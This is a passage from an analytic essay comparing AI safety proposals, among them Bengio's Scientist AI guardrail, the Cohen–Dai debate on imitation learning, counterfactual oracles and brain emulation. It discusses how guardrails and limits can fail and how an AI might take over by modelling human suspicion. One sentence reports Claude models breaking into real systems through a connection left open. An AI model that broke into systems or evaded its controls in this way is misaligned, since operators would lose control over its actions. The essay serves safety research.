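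A guardrail would check each answer before releasing it. It would compare the predicted odds of a specified harm with and without the answer, and withhold the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a set amount α or more. With α = 0.5, for example, it would withhold an answer that raised the predicted probability of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, because the log-odds would rise by about 0.69. The probabilities come from the predictor, which is still a neural network trained by gradient descent. If the predictor badly underestimates the harm, the guardrail will let the answer through.

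Bengio and colleagues therefore ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, one that raises the risk of the specified harm above a set limit even with the guardrail in place. They sort all possible predictors into bands by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the parameters are still random, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Their theorem is

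probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R.

If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. But nobody can calculate R or C directly in practice, so the theorem does not give a probability for any real system.

The argument that R is tiny depends on the premise that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the predictor has to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of them. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues describe this figure as illustrative and don't assume independence in the theorem.

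Real errors could be far from independent. In the dashboard light example, a single shortcut would keep the network from braking for any pedestrian, even though nobody rewarded it for hitting people. Similarly, a predictor that learned to treat polite messages as harmless might approve all 10,000 messages because of that one mistake. Training would correct this only if it included enough polite messages that do harm.

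Bengio doesn't expect the network to be free of errors. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he proposed that the system also estimate the reliability of each answer and reject questions when that estimate is too low. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) describes a system that may withhold knowledge but won't lie. But the reliability estimate is also learned, and it may fail in the same unfamiliar situations as the answer.

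Scientist AI is also unfinished. Bengio and colleagues describe what the labelling step must achieve but don't give a complete algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from Bengio's nonprofit, says the safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or larger agents that use the predictor. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, critics argue that the approach would be less solid in practice and might come too late to matter.

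### How messy is too messy

Cohen's main reply to Dai was that messiness is a matter of degree. It depends on how many different solutions would score well, whether the score measures what people want, and how strongly the search favours solutions that use few resources. Simulated evolution is messy in all three respects. It selects for replication, which a huge number of different behaviours can achieve and which isn't what the developers care about, and there may be little pressure against wasting resources. Training a network on a record is less messy, because the score measures the accuracy the developers want and the network's size limits its computation.

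Cohen also argued that prediction has a much smaller "solution space". Two evolved agents can replicate equally well but do very different things to the world. A predictor affects the world only through its predictions, which have to be close to the truth. The score therefore determines most of its effect on the world, however chaotic the search was at first. Dai found this explanation confusing and suggested that Cohen write a post about it, but agreed that prediction seems safer than reinforcement learning and perhaps less capable.

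The claim is plausible for situations like those in the record. Suppose the record covers 1,000 situations with two possible actions in each, and the imitator will also encounter 20 situations outside it. Always taking the recorded action fixes the imitator's responses to the first 1,000 situations, but leaves 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets of responses to the other 20. The learned algorithm alone determines which of these sets the imitator produces, so a predictor's internal workings matter outside the record, even though Cohen was right that they affect the world only through its outputs.

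Training often finds an algorithm that also works in new situations. The Manhattan navigation network trained on random walks handled detours well, while the one trained on the shortest routes did not, although the same kind of search produced both. So an operator can't judge how far to trust a network from the messiness of the search alone, because the data and the new situation also matter.

Cohen had another reason to tolerate some errors in an imitator. Dai had argued that a safe imitator needs an accurate model of human values, while a dangerous agent needs only a rough one. Cohen replied that slightly wrong values are much less dangerous in a copy of a person than in an agent trained by reinforcement learning, because people pursue their goals lazily and with common sense. An imitator would have to model people extremely badly to not care about human life at all. This is a good reason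 to prefer imitators to agents that maximise a reward, provided an imitator's errors stay moderate in new situations.

Cohen and Hutter likewise think that some kinds of AI are dangerous but imitators are not. Dai's argument needs only the premise that nobody can tell beforehand where a particular product of a messy search will fail. That premise is harder to reject than the claim that every such product fails in every new situation, which is certainly too strong. It is especially hard to reject for a situation as unusual as being one of seven billion copies.

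### Brains also came from a search

Cohen's extreme example of a messy search is evolution. In the 2019 discussion, Cohen wrote that "we're doomed" if anything interesting ever comes out of an evolutionary process, referring to programs evolved on computers. But evolution also produced the brains of the people Cohen wanted to copy, and each person's experience then shaped their brain in ways that nobody can fully trace. People still trust each other in unfamiliar situations without knowing how brains work.

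So a system can be opaque, come from a messy search and still deserve some trust. But people have reasons to trust each other that don't automatically apply to a network. They know how people have behaved in wars, famines and many other conditions. Their brains are built alike, so they can often predict someone's response by imagining their own. A person also usually has limited power and can't make thousands of copies of themselves. These reasons weaken in extreme situations, and many people would not trust a stranger with absolute power.

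The comparison also gives an example of the failure Dai feared. Evolution favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced people who enjoy sex and care about their children. When people invented reliable contraception, many chose to have fewer children than they could have raised. What people did in this new situation would have disappointed anyone who had run evolution to maximise the number of descendants.

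A network that imitates people would deserve the trust we give to people only if it worked enough like them, and we don't know whether it does. We would have more reason to expect this of a brain emulation. Its developers would scan a brain and simulate its cells, copying the mechanism that produces the behaviour instead of searching for another with the same outputs. A sufficiently accurate emulation would respond to an unfamiliar message by the same process as the original person.

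The operators of a brain emulation would still have to worry about how the emulated person would react to having no body and being easy to copy. They would also have to distinguish a real emulation from a network that only borrows ideas from the brain. Cohen commented in 2019 that an AI agent with a brain-inspired design would not be safe by default.

### Limiting what a mistake can do

A proposal can include an untrustworthy network without depending on it to behave well. Suppose a network selects one of twelve replies to send to a customer, and the staff have checked that none of the twelve could do serious harm. In an unfamiliar situation the network may choose a silly reply, but it can't send one that isn't on the list. Dai's argument doesn't apply to this kind of narrow use. The same restriction wouldn't work for Cohen's copies, because their jobs include writing code, phishing and managing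 each other.

A system can also leave unfamiliar decisions to people. Cohen's later imitator does this, and its guarantee covers every situation if the true model of the demonstrator is among its leading candidates. But a practical system would probably need a learned model to decide when to ask, and that model could misclassify an unfamiliar situation as familiar.

Dai suggested another kind of limit, the counterfactual oracle, to prevent a predictor from improving its score by influencing people. A computer selects some questions at random. For these, a team of people writes an answer without seeing the oracle's, and an automated system scores the oracle by how close its answer is to theirs. People read the oracle's answers only to the other questions, which don't affect its score. Because the selection is random, the questions whose answers people read are of the same kind as those used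 in training. This prevents one important distributional shift, but the oracle may still get a question about a subject that never came up in training.

The limits themselves can fail in unexpected ways. The Claude models that broke into real systems were supposed to have no internet access, but someone had left the connection open. Operators who rely on a limit therefore have to be sure it will hold in situations they did not plan for.

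Developers who don't deploy a system don't need to trust how it would behave in use, but they do have to worry about what other developers will deploy. Dai expected that someone might build a dangerous AGI before anyone could build safe imitators, because many tasks don't require an accurate model of people. Cohen replied that an AI couldn't take over the world without modeling how people reason strategically and what makes them suspicious. Cohen thought that learning to predict people would take most of the training, and that learning to take over would take only a little more. Developers have since trained language models in roughly that order, first on prediction and later with rewards. If the second step is short, there will be little time to use imitators to prevent dangerous agents.

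### How the proposals compare

Three common proposals rely on human judgement or behaviour during training. Imitation trains a model on a record of what people did. In training on human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to get higher predicted ratings. In debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a person decides which argument is better. Amplification, a related method, trains a model to imitate a person who can consult AI assistants, then uses that model as the assistant in the next round.

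| Proposal | Learned part | What must hold in new situations | What could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The predictor of people's actions | It still predicts what those people would do | Putting the same people in the same situation, or working out the network's algorithm |
| Human feedback | The model and the predictor of ratings | Higher predicted ratings still mean better conduct | New ratings from people who can judge the results |
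| Debate or amplification | The debaters or the assistants | Better arguments still win, or good partial answers still combine into a good whole | Questions whose answers the testers know but the judges don't |
| Formally verified system | Often the controller, the certificates and parts of the world model | The world model and the specification still fit reality | A proof checker for the proof, with audits and monitoring for the assumptions |
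| Brain emulation | The original brain, and any settings fitted to data | The simulation stays accurate and the person stays safe | Comparison with living brain tissue and with the original person |

Every proposal in the table relies on some assumption about new situations, so none completely avoids Dai's worry. Some of these assumptions are easier to examine than others. People may be able to read a formally verified system's specification and argue about it before anything goes wrong. For an imitator, the corresponding assumption is about a learned algorithm, and researchers have fully worked out such algorithms only in very small networks.

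Amplification can also create its own distributional shift. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen considered what happens if the person in training starts acting as a manager and delegates all the detailed work. The model then gets no more training on the delegated tasks, such as making a good spreadsheet for a manager. Developers could schedule training on those tasks, but they would have to anticipate which ones the model will need.

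### Whether to assume the argument is false

Cohen advised technical researchers to proceed as if general arguments against all AI safety proposals were false. If Dai was right, people who work on policy could prepare the world to wait until there was enough computing power to run safe algorithms, even if there was already enough to run dangerous ones. Cohen thought they should be doing this anyway.

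This advice makes sense for a researcher choosing between technical projects. Suppose Dai's argument has an 80 percent chance of being right, in which case every technical project fails. If it is wrong, project A has a 30 percent chance of success and project B a 20 percent chance. Overall, A has a 6 percent chance and B a 4 percent chance, so A is the better choice whether or not the researcher assumes the argument is false.

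The advice can mislead someone choosing between technical work and policy. Suppose a campaign to delay dangerous AI has a 10 percent chance of success whether or not Dai is right. The campaign is then a better choice than project A, which has an overall chance of 6 percent. But someone who assumed Dai was wrong would choose project A, because its chance would then be 30 percent.

Dai gave several reasons to keep examining the argument. It might not apply to every new proposal, or someone might find a general flaw in it. If it is false, researchers who just assume so may never learn why, and the reason could guide their work. If technical researchers rarely discuss the argument, people in policy may conclude that those researchers aren't worried and become too optimistic. And if the argument is sound, some of the money and people devoted to technical safety might do more good elsewhere.

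Dai also thought that billions of people might die while the world waited for safe algorithms, and that the global coordination needed to wait could itself be dangerous. Governments would probably not even consider waiting unless they were convinced that AI safety is very hard, so Dai saw producing convincing evidence of that difficulty, if it is real, as one of the main purposes of technical research.

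Cohen thought these reasons were fair and had not meant to shut down discussion. Researchers could assume in their other work that Dai's argument was false and still try to find out where it went wrong. An operator deciding whether to start the copies can't make the same assumption. If it is wrong, a researcher may waste years on a project that fails, but the operator will have given power to copies that may not behave like people.
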